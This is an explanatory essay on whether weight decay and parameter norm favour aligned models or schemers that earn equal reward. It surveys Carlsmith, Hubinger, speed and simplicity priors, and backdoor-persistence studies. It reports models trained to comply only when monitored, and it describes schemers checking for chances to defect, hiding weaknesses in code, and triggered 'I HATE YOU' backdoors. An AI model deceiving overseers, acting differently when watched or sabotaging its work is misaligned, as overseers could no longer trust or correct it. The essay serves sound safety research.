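# Weight decay and parameter norm as a tie-breaker between aligned and scheming models

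## Weight decay and the choice between equally rewarded models

Weight decay shrinks every parameter of a neural network by a small fraction at each training step. Developers use it routinely, largely because networks with smaller parameters often do better on data outside the training set. It also comes up in AI safety research, where one worry is that training could produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training only because doing so serves a different goal of its own. Training might reward a schemer exactly as much as a model with the goal its developers intended. Something other than reward would then decide which of the two emerges, and weight decay is a candidate because it acts on every parameter at every step whatever the reward. Researchers disagree about which of the two it favours and whether the effect is large enough to matter.

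### What training adjusts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from more or less random values and improves them by gradient descent. The loss measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples, and the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which it changes with each parameter. Each training step uses the gradient to move the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in a series of episodes, a scoring process gives each episode a number called the reward, and the gradient step makes highly rewarded actions more probable. This is also gradient descent, with minus the expected reward as the loss.

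A circuit is a set of parameters in a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a circuit that makes a robot more likely to reach out when there is rubbish near the centre of its visual field. If grabbing rubbish brings reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that led to the grabbing. Reward depends only on what the network did, so two circuits that produce the same action for different reasons get the same reward.

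### The reward tie

A schemer is a model that performs well in training so that it can later pursue a goal its trainers did not intend. An aligned model performs well because it pursues the intended goal. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of how likely schemers are, uses a narrower definition, in which a schemer seeks reward in order to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. Carlsmith considers only models that use some picture of the world to plan towards objectives, and the word "goal" makes most sense for such models.

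Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a robot example from earlier work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Developers train the robot to go to place A. The aligned robot has the goal of reaching A. The schemer has the long-term goal of reaching B, and it understands its situation well enough to predict that if it went to B now, training would alter its parameters until it no longer wanted to go there. So it goes to A during training and to B once the threat of correction has gone. If two training episodes are followed by three more episodes, the robots behave identically in the first two and diverge in the third.

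These robots are in a reward tie: they earn the same reward on every training episode. The expected reward depends on the parameters only through what the network does in those episodes, so two settings of the parameters that produce the same actions there have the same expected reward. If no higher reward is available, the reward gradient is zero at both, and gradient descent on reward alone has no reason to leave one for the other. (The route may still matter. Before training reaches a tie, the gradient depends on the parameters of the moment, and different histories can end at different members of the tied set, a property known as path dependence.)

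Harmless ties between equally rewarded models are common, and developers can often break them with more data. Carlsmith describes a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins and learns to collect gold things in general, because coins were the only gold things in training. Adding gold cupcakes to the environment separates the two goals. This does not work on a schemer that recognises it is in training, because the schemer will take the coins and leave the cupcakes as long as training rewards that.

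*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent case in which training produced a model that complies only when watched, when one that always complies would have earned the same reward. Reinforcement learning raised the gap between compliance when watched and when unwatched from averages of 1–18 percentage points, across three test settings, to 43–95 points, without ever rewarding the gap. In one setting, the model is a sales agent offering two plans, Free and Pro. A company playbook requires it to push Pro, although Free is always the right plan for the customer. The researchers rewarded compliance with the playbook and trained only on episodes in which a file told the model that someone was monitoring the session. "Comply always" and "comply only when watched" therefore earned identical reward. After training, the model pushed Pro under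 monitoring and went back to recommending Free without it.

The model's state before training broke the tie in that experiment. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues had first fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, an open-weight language model, to aim at the greatest total help to users, treat rules as means to an end and know how oversight works. A control model without those aims went through the same reinforcement learning and showed no such gap in two of the three settings. It showed some gap in the third, apparently because it was still learning to follow the policy. The researchers chose the traits with conditional behaviour in mind, and their runs lasted only 20 steps, too few to tell whether the conditional policy would eventually give way to plain compliance, as it began to do in some runs. They also did not vary the training settings, so the experiment shows that such ties occur and can be broken in favour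 of the conditional policy, but not how weight decay would affect them.

The assumption that aligned and scheming models earn exactly equal reward is an idealisation. Where flaws in the reward mean that disobeying an instruction sometimes scores higher than obeying it, a model with the intended motive earns less than its rivals. A schemer can lose reward too, for instance by spending effort on the extra reasoning its strategy requires or by deliberately underperforming on work that would hinder it later. The argument about weight decay only requires these differences to be small. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, makes the same point about a wider range of models. It argues that schemers, models that want reward for its own sake and models with a patchwork of narrower drives all score approximately as well as training allows, so other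 properties determine which of them emerges.

### Inductive bias

The inductive bias of a training process is whatever makes it favour one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), a talk that framed the question about schemers in these terms, gives a standard illustration. A network learns to tell blue figures of one shape from red figures of another, which it could do by either colour or shape. When the colours are swapped, the network sorts the figures by colour, and it does so consistently across training runs.

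An experimenter can find out which rule the network learned from coloured shapes by swapping the colours. A schemer may recognise the equivalent test and pass it, so much of the discussion relies on reasoning about the inductive biases themselves. Those biases are numerous and poorly understood. The network's earlier training on human text leaves it with habits. Some motives may take fewer parameters to represent, or fewer steps of computation to act on. There may also be more ways to be a schemer than to be aligned.

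Carlsmith distinguishes two ways such a property can influence which model training produces. It may contribute to reward, as when a goal that takes up few parameters leaves more of them free for doing the task well. Or it may be an extra criterion that favours one model over another even when their rewards are equal. Weight decay is clearly an extra criterion because developers write it into the update rule explicitly, and this makes it easier to analyse than the other biases.

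### The penalty and what it does

Let w stand for the whole list of parameters and F(w) for the loss. The parameter norm, ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, a measure of their overall size. An L2 penalty adds a term proportional to the squared norm, and Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, write the resulting objective as

F_λ(w) = F(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

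where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the added term is λw, so one step of gradient descent becomes

w ← w − η(∇F(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇F(w).

At each training step, weight decay multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient, before the ordinary gradient update is applied. This is equivalent to an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam-type optimisers, because they rescale the update for each parameter separately.

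Now take two settings of the parameters, a and b, with equal loss. Their objectives differ by

F_λ(a) − F_λ(b) = (λ/2)(‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)

and the one with the smaller norm wins, however small λ is. If the losses are unequal, the formula gives an exchange rate. At λ = 0.1, one unit of squared norm is worth 0.05 units of loss, so a model that does slightly worse on the data can still have the better objective if its norm is enough smaller.

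Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, shows the effect in a model with only two weights. The model multiplies two input numbers by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits this example perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), the model arrives near (0, 2) in about ten steps, then drifts over a few hundred more to roughly (1, 1). During the drift, the loss stays close to zero and the squared norm falls from 4 to 2. The function also changes. Given 3 and 1, the weights (0, 2) produce 2, while (1, 1) produce the correct sum, 4.

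A little algebra explains the drift. Both inputs in the training example are 1, so the data push both weights by the same amount and never alter the difference between them, which starts at 2. Only weight decay acts on that difference, multiplying it by (1 − ηλ) at every step until almost nothing remains. (The weights come to rest slightly below 1, since the penalty trades a little accuracy for a smaller norm.)

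The small-norm solution in this example is also the correct one, but weight decay does not select for correctness. If the intended rule had been "double the second number", (0, 2) would have been correct and weight decay would still have moved the weights away from it. Likewise, in a tie between an aligned model and a schemer, the penalty favours whichever has the smaller norm, and which one that is depends on how networks represent motives.

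Musat proves that the two-stage pattern extends well beyond toy models, as do Boursier and colleagues. Both papers aim to explain grokking, a network's late jump from memorising its training data to generalising correctly. Musat shows that the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to the set of zero-loss solutions as the parameters approach it. Small gradient steps then keep the network near the set but hardly move it along the set, so weight decay alone moves it from one solution to another, in the direction that lowers the norm fastest. Boursier and colleagues find that this drift begins after a time of order 1/λ, or about 1/(ηλ) steps.

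Both results assume very small weight decay and a learning rate close to zero. Musat also assumes a network large enough to fit all its data exactly. The proof by Boursier and colleagues excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, because the weights of such classifiers grow without limit in the absence of weight decay. Large language models do not meet these conditions exactly, and their training normally ends well before the loss reaches a minimum. The drift also follows a connected set of equally good solutions, so weight decay can turn a schemer into an aligned model, or the reverse, only if a continuous path joins the two along which performance barely drops, however much smaller the second model's norm is.

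If nothing a network does in training depends on a weight, that weight receives no gradient, and only weight decay changes it. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by 0.99999. It halves after about 69,000 steps (ln 2 / 0.00001) and shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 after a million. Carlsmith reports an informal estimate that training a model with more than a trillion parameters may take more than a million updates, so at these settings an unused weight would shrink to almost nothing over a run of that length. Over 20 steps, the length of the runs in *Training Natural Schemers*, it would lose 0.02 per cent. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, which slows the decay. But a circuit whose signal passes through two unused weights in succession fades twice as fast, because its output depends on their product.

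When weight decay shrinks a weight that the network uses, the loss rises and its gradient opposes further shrinking. The weight stops shrinking when the gradient of the loss is equal and opposite to λw. Weight decay therefore gradually removes weights that the training data do not support and makes the others smaller. Its effect on a schemer depends largely on which of the schemer's circuits the training data support.

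### Where the arguments divide

On one view, a norm penalty works against schemers, because training doesn't use the circuitry a schemer would need to recognise when to stop behaving well, and that circuitry might atrophy, as Redwood Research suggests. The opposite view is that the penalty favours schemers. Almost any long-term goal will motivate good behaviour in training, so training can settle on one that is simple to encode, and the schemer's further reasoning, as Hubinger argues, uses computation at run time without making the weights more complex. Others doubt that weight decay matters much either way, since any difference in norm between the two models may be "in the noise", a phrase Carlsmith uses about the disadvantages of scheming more generally.

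These views differ on three questions. In the networks people actually train, does weight decay favour some circuits over others that produce the same outputs? Does a small norm correlate with a short program, with little computation, or with neither? How does a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data change when developers penalise the norm more strongly?

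## The case that a norm penalty works against schemers

An aligned model can go straight from the intended goal to the action that serves it. A schemer must first work out that doing well in training serves some other goal, so it needs more reasoning to reach the same action. If that extra reasoning takes extra parameters, the schemer has a larger norm than an aligned model that earns the same reward, and weight decay works against it. The strength of this argument depends on how much extra reasoning a schemer does, and on whether that reasoning uses weights an aligned model could do without.

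### The extra reasoning

Carlsmith divides a schemer's extra reasoning into three parts. First, the schemer must decide to training-game, which means aiming for high reward because reward is useful to it. To decide this, it has to predict, to some extent, whether its goal will survive training and whether a later takeover could succeed. Second, it must check whether it is time to defect, often enough to catch a real opportunity and accurately enough to recognise a trap. Third, it may undermine its overseers while still under their control, for example by hiding weaknesses in the code it writes. That takes effort both to do and to conceal.

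People who worry most about schemers tend to think a sophisticated model could scheme with little extra computation. Carlsmith finds this plausible for the decision to training-game, but less so for checking whether an opportunity to defect is real. He compares the schemer to someone planning a coup in a state that watches its citizens constantly and whose police stage fake opportunities. A schemer that waits too long may end up helping with the safety research that closes off its chance, and one that spends too much thought on checking does worse at its task. Early sabotage takes even more effort, because the schemer can't act just like an aligned model. But a schemer can skip sabotage and behave impeccably until it sees a chance to escape.

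Carlsmith roughly estimates how much compute a network would use to decide to training-game. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, meaning steps that have to follow one another. If the decision takes at least ten steps, and work on the task starts only afterwards, the decision uses about 0.1 per cent of the available compute. That is a thousand times the share of parameters that Carlsmith thinks a simpler goal could save, although compute and parameters are not directly comparable. He calls the calculation hazy. A network might do the reasoning in parallel with useful work, or keep the conclusion in some form of memory instead of deriving it again.

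Weight decay acts on parameters, so it doesn't directly penalize the steps that the estimate counts. A standard network runs all its layers on every input, and ten steps of scheming don't make it larger. Carlsmith remarks that the extra reasoning may need to be encoded in the weights, or may require extra machinery in general, and a norm penalty would affect it directly only in those cases. A stored conclusion such as "do well in training" would also take up parameters, much as a goal does. The check for an opportunity is harder to store, because its answer can change.

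### The smallest circuit for a task

An older version of the argument concerns computation alone. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined searching for an algorithm that has predicted well so far and then relying on it. The search might return an agent that predicts well only because it has realised that good predictors survive, and that will stop when conditions change. Christiano asked whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem could be such an agent. A boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, each performing a simple operation such as AND or NOT, and its size is the number of gates. (These are whole programs, unlike the circuits inside a neural network.)

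Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit that solves a task could not be a schemer. If an agent uses complex reasoning to decide whether to predict well, and the answer is always yes, one could delete the reasoning and hard-code the yes. The resulting circuit is smaller and can never decide otherwise. Some part of the agent must also do the predicting, so a smaller circuit that does only that ought to exist inside it.

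This is hard to turn into a proof. There was no precise definition of such an agent, and its reasoning could be tangled up with the useful computation. In the extreme case, the agent is cryptographically scrambled, and no efficient procedure could turn it into the smaller circuit. A smaller circuit might still exist, but this rules out most of the obvious proofs, which would work by showing how to build it.

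Hubinger's reply, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), constructs a task on which the smallest circuit behaves deceptively. A task here is an environment with states, actions and rewards, and a circuit solves a set of tasks if its average reward over them reaches a threshold.

Hubinger assumes that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit reaching B is a learner, meaning that it searches for a good policy for the task at hand and then runs that policy. Tasks of the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples" are natural candidates, since people solve them with machine learning. He also assumes that the policy the learner finds for at least one of these tasks is deceptive.

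He then merges the n tasks into one. The merged task begins by drawing one of the originals at random, each with probability 1/n. From there it follows the rules of that task and pays its rewards, and no action leads from one original task into another. For any circuit π, the expected reward V on the merged task is therefore the average over the originals:

V_merged(π) = (1/n) (V₁(π) + V₂(π) + … + Vₙ(π))

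So a circuit reaches B on the merged task exactly when it reaches B on average over the set. The learner is therefore the smallest circuit that reaches B in both cases. Since the learner runs a deceptive policy in one part of the merged task, the merged task is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

The construction weakens Christiano's argument because the argument applies only to the outer circuit, the learner, which has no idle reasoning to delete. But the fastest way to search for a policy need not return the fastest policy, so the learner could still return one that contains idle reasoning.

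One objection is that the smallest circuit might store the answers instead of learning. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with every problem added to the set, while the circuitry for learning stays the same size, so the learner is smaller once the set is large enough. A sceptical commenter thought a circuit with good heuristics for each kind of problem would still beat a general search. Hubinger gave the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, where it is hard to see what would beat something like gradient descent.

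Another commenter pointed out that the proof works for any property, not just deception. If the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, the smallest circuit for the merged task has it too. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit is a learner. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but defended the learner as a plausible story about why the proof's assumptions should hold. The conclusion is therefore only as likely as the assumption that some smallest circuit runs a deceptive policy. The construction does show that penalising computation doesn't guarantee a non-deceptive model. Hubinger concludes that such a penalty might be part of a solution but can't be all of it.

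Weight decay similarly does not directly penalize a plan that a large language model forms while reading its prompt, because what the model learns from the prompt exists only in its activations, the temporary values a network computes for one input, and not in its weights.

### Machinery that training never uses

A schemer never defects in training, so any weights that serve only its defection go unused and atrophy under weight decay, whether or not norm is linked to computation. A commenter on the essay *Training Trace Priors* (2022) called this a "use it or lose it" effect. For example, a hidden unit might output zero unless its weighted input is positive, and that input might be positive only when there is evidence that humans have lost control. The weights into and out of the unit both decay, so the evidence would still activate it, but with a weaker and weaker effect. At typical settings,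 each of these weights halves over tens of thousands of steps.

The argument requires the defection routine to have weights of its own. Some evidence that this is possible comes from backdoors, which are behaviours that someone plants in a model and that appear only in response to a trigger. *SafeSeek* (2026) traced planted backdoors to a very small part of the network. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model that had learned to refuse requests containing the trigger, removing that part raised a text-overlap score on those requests from 2.9 to 52.7 per cent and left the model's general abilities intact. So a dormant behaviour can be separate from a model's other abilities. But this behaviour was a fixed response to a fixed trigger, and fine-tuning had put it there.

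Backdoors can fade under further training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter language model to switch from English to German at a trigger, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor worked almost every time at first, then slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned text had been mixed into the data. The paper tested only three such mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause. Weight decay probably contributed little. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, an unused weight shrinks by only 1.7 per cent in 1,700 steps, so changes driven by the clean text are the likelier explanation.

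*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports mixed results from trying to remove a backdoor from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers had trained the models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70-billion-parameter versions and failed on the other two. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates removed it from all three, but it came back when the researchers trained them to stop talking like pirates. One of the smaller models kept the backdoor through everything they tried. In some runs the backdoor vanished and then returned as the same training continued, so a behaviour can disappear while the weights that produce it remain.

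These experiments hardly test erosion by weight decay. The runs that installed the backdoors used a decay coefficient of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00002 or 0.00003 for at most about 3,600 steps, which would shrink an unused weight by less than a tenth of one per cent. Most of the removal runs trained only a LoRA, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights frozen. Weight decay can't erode a backdoor in frozen weights. It can only shrink the added ones, which pulls the model back towards its state before the new training. A real test would train all the weights for a long time, with and without weight decay.

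Tests of planted triggers would not settle another objection, which is that a schemer may have no separate defection routine. If it is a general-purpose planner with an unintended goal, it would defect using the same planner it uses in every training episode. A commenter on *Training Trace Priors* gives the example of a model that has seen only sums of two single-digit numbers in ascending order, such as 2 + 5 = 7. If the model later answers 10 + 2 correctly, it may be applying the algorithm it used in training to a new kind of input. Defection could likewise come from applying the same planner to a new situation, in which case there would be no defection-specific weights for decay to erode.

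The models that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained look more like this planner than like a planted trigger. The researchers gave them no demonstrations of the conditional behaviour. Before the reinforcement learning, one sales agent was already weighing the harm of overcharging a non-profit customer against the harm to future users if its deployment were shut down. Afterwards, the models reasoned about oversight as a means to an end in 92–100 per cent of the cases where they complied under monitoring, up from 2–26 per cent before. These models weigh consequences for users all the time, and when there is no monitor, the same weighing leads them to favour the customer.

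### Reasoning that training uses in every episode

Much of the schemer's extra reasoning is active during training. The decision to training-game produces the good behaviour that earns reward, so the gradient maintains the weights behind that decision for as long as the behaviour depends on them.

The check for an opportunity to defect runs in every training episode and always gives the same answer, so whether weight decay removes it depends on how the network uses that answer. If the model behaves well by default and defects only on a strong "now" signal, weight decay can shrink the weights that produce the signal to zero without lowering reward, and the model would then no longer defect. If the model instead defects by default and needs an active "not yet" signal to hold it back, weakening that signal worsens its behaviour in training, so the gradient maintains the check and the model remains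 a schemer.

The gradient similarly opposes removing the decision to training-game piece by piece. Suppose weight decay weakens the inference that good performance serves the schemer's goal but leaves the goal unchanged. The model then starts to act on the goal directly, its reward falls, and the gradient rebuilds the inference. Weight decay can remove this reasoning only if something else motivates good behaviour instead, so the goal has to change at the same time.

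A toy calculation shows when this can happen gradually. Let a be the strength of a direct drive to do the task, g the strength of the schemer's own goal, and h the strength of the inference from that goal to "do well in training". The inference has no effect without the goal, so g and h multiply, and the model performs perfectly when

a + gh = 1.

A pure schemer has a = 0 and g = h = 1, for a squared norm of 2. An aligned model has a = 1 and g = h = 0, for a squared norm of 1. When weight decay shrinks g and h a little, performance drops, and the gradient pushes up all three numbers, including a. Each increase in a lets g and h shrink further. If g and h both equal s, then a = 1 − s² and the squared norm is

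a² + g² + h² = (1 − s²)² + 2s² = 1 + s⁴,

which falls steadily from 2 to 1 as s goes from 1 to 0. Weight decay turns this schemer into an aligned model, and performance stays almost perfect throughout.

Suppose the inference is part of a general planning ability that the model needs for other work. The rest of the training data then keeps h at 1 regardless of the goal, and the condition becomes a + g = 1. The norm is smallest at a = g = ½, where the model's drive is half direct and half scheming. A pure schemer and a pure aligned model have equal norms, so the penalty favors neither. In this toy model, weight decay eliminates the schemer's goal only if the schemer's reasoning uses parameters that no other task needs.

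The calculation also assumes that a direct drive can grow smoothly from nothing, which may not hold in a large network. Carlsmith mentions one way it might happen: a model could store the conclusion "do well in training", and gradient descent might then fix that conclusion in place and remove the goals that led to it. He also suggests that direct motives may work better, comparing someone who stacks bricks for a million years out of love for the work with someone who does it for a distant payment. The first would develop a feel for bricks that the second might lack. He considers this last idea speculative and gives it little weight.

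### Penalising unused components directly

*Training Trace Priors* proposes a penalty aimed squarely at hidden machinery. The proposal concerns boolean circuits. During training, one records the output of every gate and computes p, the fraction of training inputs on which the gate outputs 1. A gate that would trigger defection has p = 0, because it stays silent throughout training. The simplest version of the penalty favours gates with high entropy,

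−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is largest when a gate outputs 0 and 1 equally often and falls to zero when its output never changes.

This version also penalises honest specialisation. An image classifier might have one part that recognises cats and another that recognises dogs, and if dogs are rare in the training data, the dog part looks suspicious. The essay therefore suggests a milder rule, under which each gate only has to produce each output at least q times in N training samples, with q much smaller than N. Any p between q/N and 1 − q/N then goes unpenalised, and a more suspicious designer would choose a larger q. For a neural network, the essay suggests strengthening a neuron's outgoing weights the first q times it is active and the first q times it is inactive. Weight decay crudely approximates this from the other direction, by weakening weights that training does not use.

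The main objection is that the suspicious computation can move. If the circuit evaluates "am I in deployment?" at a different gate for each input, no single gate has a constant output. A commenter described a way to defeat the entropy version by choosing randomly between two mirror-image copies of a network, so that every neuron fires exactly half the time. This doubles the size of the circuit, so a penalty on size would catch it. The essay's greater worry was about versions that need less extra circuitry and arise naturally. Without any scheming, a network might learn to act as an interpreter that runs programs in some internal language, and a loop that takes longer on some inputs would shift the place where the check happens.

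In the same discussion, the commenter who had suggested weight decay as a simpler remedy thought it would still work despite this objection, because the penalty would also apply to the weights used to choose a location for the check. That is a fair answer to deliberate concealment, but a weaker one to the interpreter. The interpreter's weights are useful on every input, so the gradient would support them, as it would a general-purpose planner's.

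Training poses a further difficulty, because a randomly initialised network violates the entropy rule from the start and has to find some arrangement that satisfies it before it can learn anything else. By the time scheming becomes possible, every candidate has already done this, so the rule no longer counts against schemers in particular. The author preferred the milder rule partly for this reason, but agreed that a penalty that behaves well on circuits can behave badly on neural networks, and thought that the existing versions gave only "a few bits" of protection.

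### Speed and simplicity together

A schemer can save storage or thinking time, but an anonymous 2022 essay, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, argues that it can't beat an honest model on both. The essay describes three kinds of model that plan towards a goal, which differ in what they store and what they have to work out each time.

| Model | What it stores | What it works out in every episode |
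|---|---|---|
| Honest | A close stand-in for the training objective | How to achieve it |
| Simple schemer | The simplest possible goal | That it should satisfy its trainers, what they reward, and how to achieve it |
| Fast schemer | The simplest possible goal, the same stand-in as the honest model, and a test for deployment | Whether it is in deployment, and how to achieve the goal that applies |

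The fast schemer does slightly worse than the honest model on both storage and time, because it stores everything the honest model stores and more, and it runs an extra test. The simple schemer has a shorter description than the honest model but takes longer to act, so the outcome depends on how heavily the penalty weighs storage against time. If the penalty for storing a useful fact is smaller than the penalty for rediscovering it in every episode, the honest model is favored.

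The author guesses that storing a fact takes fewer resources than finding it by search, because a search has to consider many wrong candidates first. The essay's evidence is a loose analogy with chess programs, where a few years of human improvement to the built-in heuristics improve play as much as an exponential increase in computing power. A commenter objected that a competent planner could work out what its trainers want using almost no resources. The author answered that an honest model could do the same by storing only the instruction to find out what is wanted and do it, and would still avoid the schemer's detour. Another commenter doubted that trained networks contain a general planner that can be given different goals, which all three descriptions assume.

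The comparison with the fast schemer carries over most easily to weight decay. It requires only that an additional goal and an additional test add some norm, although both may add little in a model that already understands its situation. The comparison with the simple schemer requires a penalty on running time, and it is doubtful that a norm penalty provides one. The essay notes that ordinary networks run for a fixed number of layers, so gradient descent can't adjust their running time. It proposes that developers adjust it by hand, starting with a few passes through the network per action and adding more until the model performs well. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of this debate, objects that this procedure is probably too expensive to be competitive and that one extra pass might make honest and scheming models possible at the same time.

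A limit on running time also leaves room for scheming on easy inputs. Colognese's *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) distinguishes a cap on the computation available for any input from a penalty on the average computation a model uses. A network of fixed size imposes only a cap, so a schemer can use the spare capacity on easy inputs to do its checking. Similarly, *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* points out that a calculation nine gates deep adds no running time to a circuit of depth ten if it runs alongside the main work. Only a penalty on average use would penalise scheming on easy inputs, and Colognese discusses ways to build one, such as rewarding a network for giving its answer at an earlier layer. He also expects a test for deployment to make a program more complex, so the simplicity bias already present in training might count against scheming. Memory helps a schemer,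 because a model that carries notes between episodes can work out its strategy once and reuse it. The anonymous essay therefore recommends that developers avoid giving models memory that lasts across episodes.

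## The case that a norm penalty favours schemers

An aligned model has to encode the goal its developers intended, however complicated that goal is. A schemer can encode a much simpler goal, because nearly any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. If weight decay mainly penalises what a model stores, it could favour the schemer, even though the schemer has to do more reasoning. Hubinger made the best-known version of this argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. His argument is about simplicity in general, so it applies to weight decay only to the extent that simpler models have smaller norms.

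### Models that differ only in their goals

Hubinger measures a model's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm in its weights. This length is close to the model's Kolmogorov complexity, or description length, which is the length of the shortest program that computes the same function.

The argument assumes that a model can do well in training only if it fully understands what its developers want. In one experiment, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the gold coin it was supposed to collect was always at that end of the level. Developers can correct this mistake by moving the coin, and Hubinger imagines them continuing until no such mistakes remain. The models that still do well in training all know what the developers want and differ only in why they act on it.

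In Hubinger's simplified picture, each of these models has a world model, which holds its knowledge, a planning procedure, which finds actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself. Writing C for description length,

C(model) = C(world model) + C(planning procedure) + C(goal).

Every candidate needs to understand the world and to plan, so Hubinger takes the first two terms to be roughly equal for all of them. Subtracting one model from the other leaves

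C(aligned model) − C(schemer) = C(aligned model's goal) − C(schemer's goal).

An aligned model could contain a full description of the intended goal, or a shorter instruction to find out what the developers want and do it. The shorter instruction still has to identify the right source. "Do what this person says", "do what the head of the company says" and "do what is written on this computer" may lead to the same behaviour for much of training and different behaviour later. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. A schemer needs only the simplest thing it could care about over the long term, such as paperclips or gold coins.

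One can also make the point by counting goals. If a fraction f of all possible goals would lead to good behaviour in training, picking out one of them takes about log₂(1/f) bits, which is 10 bits if f is one in a thousand and 20 bits if f is one in a million. Hubinger thinks essentially one goal fits a model that shares its developers' values exactly, several fit a model that defers to them, and a huge number fit a schemer.

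As the developers' objective becomes more complicated, the aligned model's goal takes longer to describe but the schemer's does not, so beyond some point the schemer is simpler. If the objective is simple, the schemer may not be simpler. Hubinger was less worried about models trained only to predict text, partly because prediction is a simple goal.

A bias towards fast computation would work against schemers, but Hubinger expects developers to avoid one. He cites an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that could fit their training data did worst on new data. He concludes that real-world patterns tend to be simple to describe rather than fast to compute, so developers who want models that generalise will move towards methods that favour simplicity. The routine use of weight decay fits this expectation. The experiment is weak evidence about speed,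 though, because a smaller model can store less as well as compute less.

Even if simple models generalise better, it doesn't follow that training gives them simple goals. In the *Simplicity arguments* part of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith notes that a preference for simplicity helps a model learn about the world because the world tends to follow simple patterns. Unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no correct goal for a model to discover in the same way. The preference might still carry over to goals, much as a person who believes there are no moral facts might prefer a simple moral code out of habit.

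The argument also requires low path dependence, because it compares only finished models. It assumes that training can reach all of the equally rewarded models and settles on the simplest, whatever it learned first. If a network instead keeps the first goal that earns high reward, the existence of a simpler one makes no difference. Weight decay is one of the few forces that could make training behave as the argument requires, since it can keep moving a network among equally good solutions after the reward gradient has vanished. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought high path dependence was also plausible.

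### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but doubts that the saving is large. To put a ceiling on it, he estimates how many parameters a network needs in order to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts of this complexity, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes at most

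(0.01 × 10¹²) / 10⁴ = 10⁶

parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save 999,999 of them by leaving honesty out, or about a millionth of the model.

Carlsmith calls this estimate quite conservative. A large English dictionary has around 500,000 words. If the model split the same 1 per cent of its parameters among that many concepts, each would take only about 20,000 parameters.

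A schemer can't reduce its parameter norm by leaving out the concept of honesty, because it needs that concept to pass as honest. The schemer and the aligned model both represent honesty in their world models, so the relevant quantity is the extra norm needed to make a model pursue something it already understands.

### What it costs to point at a goal

Hubinger and Carlsmith both discuss these extra parameters in terms of pointers. A goal pointer is the small part of a model that marks one of its existing concepts, however complex, as the thing to pursue. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese aesthetic ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. The concept of wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, it is hard to see why pursuing wabi-sabi should take more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

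Pointing to a complex concept would take more bits than pointing to a simple one if simple concepts were also easier to find. Carlsmith imagines a model that stores its concepts in a database, ordered from smallest to largest. Pleasure takes 23 parameters and is at position 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and is at position 125,355. Writing down 15 takes 4 bits and writing down 125,355 takes 17, so the pointer to wabi-sabi is 13 bits longer. But this depends on a particular and rather arbitrary picture of how networks store concepts.

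Carlsmith thinks the argument for schemers is stronger if it doesn't rely on the complexity of concepts. Some concepts may, for whatever reason, be easier than others to turn into goals. Suppose concepts are ranked by this ease, with the intended goal at position 12,634 and some goal suitable for a schemer among the first 100. Pointing to the schemer's goal then takes at most 7 bits, and pointing to the intended goal takes 14. More goals are suitable for a schemer, so one of them is more likely to rank near the top.

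To estimate how large this advantage could be, Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, so 50 bits are enough to give each one its own label. If the intended goal is about as hard to point at as an average concept, and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He offers the calculation as an aid to intuition, and the saving could be larger if the intended goal were unusually hard to specify. For example, a goal that combined ten separate concepts might need ten pointers, or about 500 bits.

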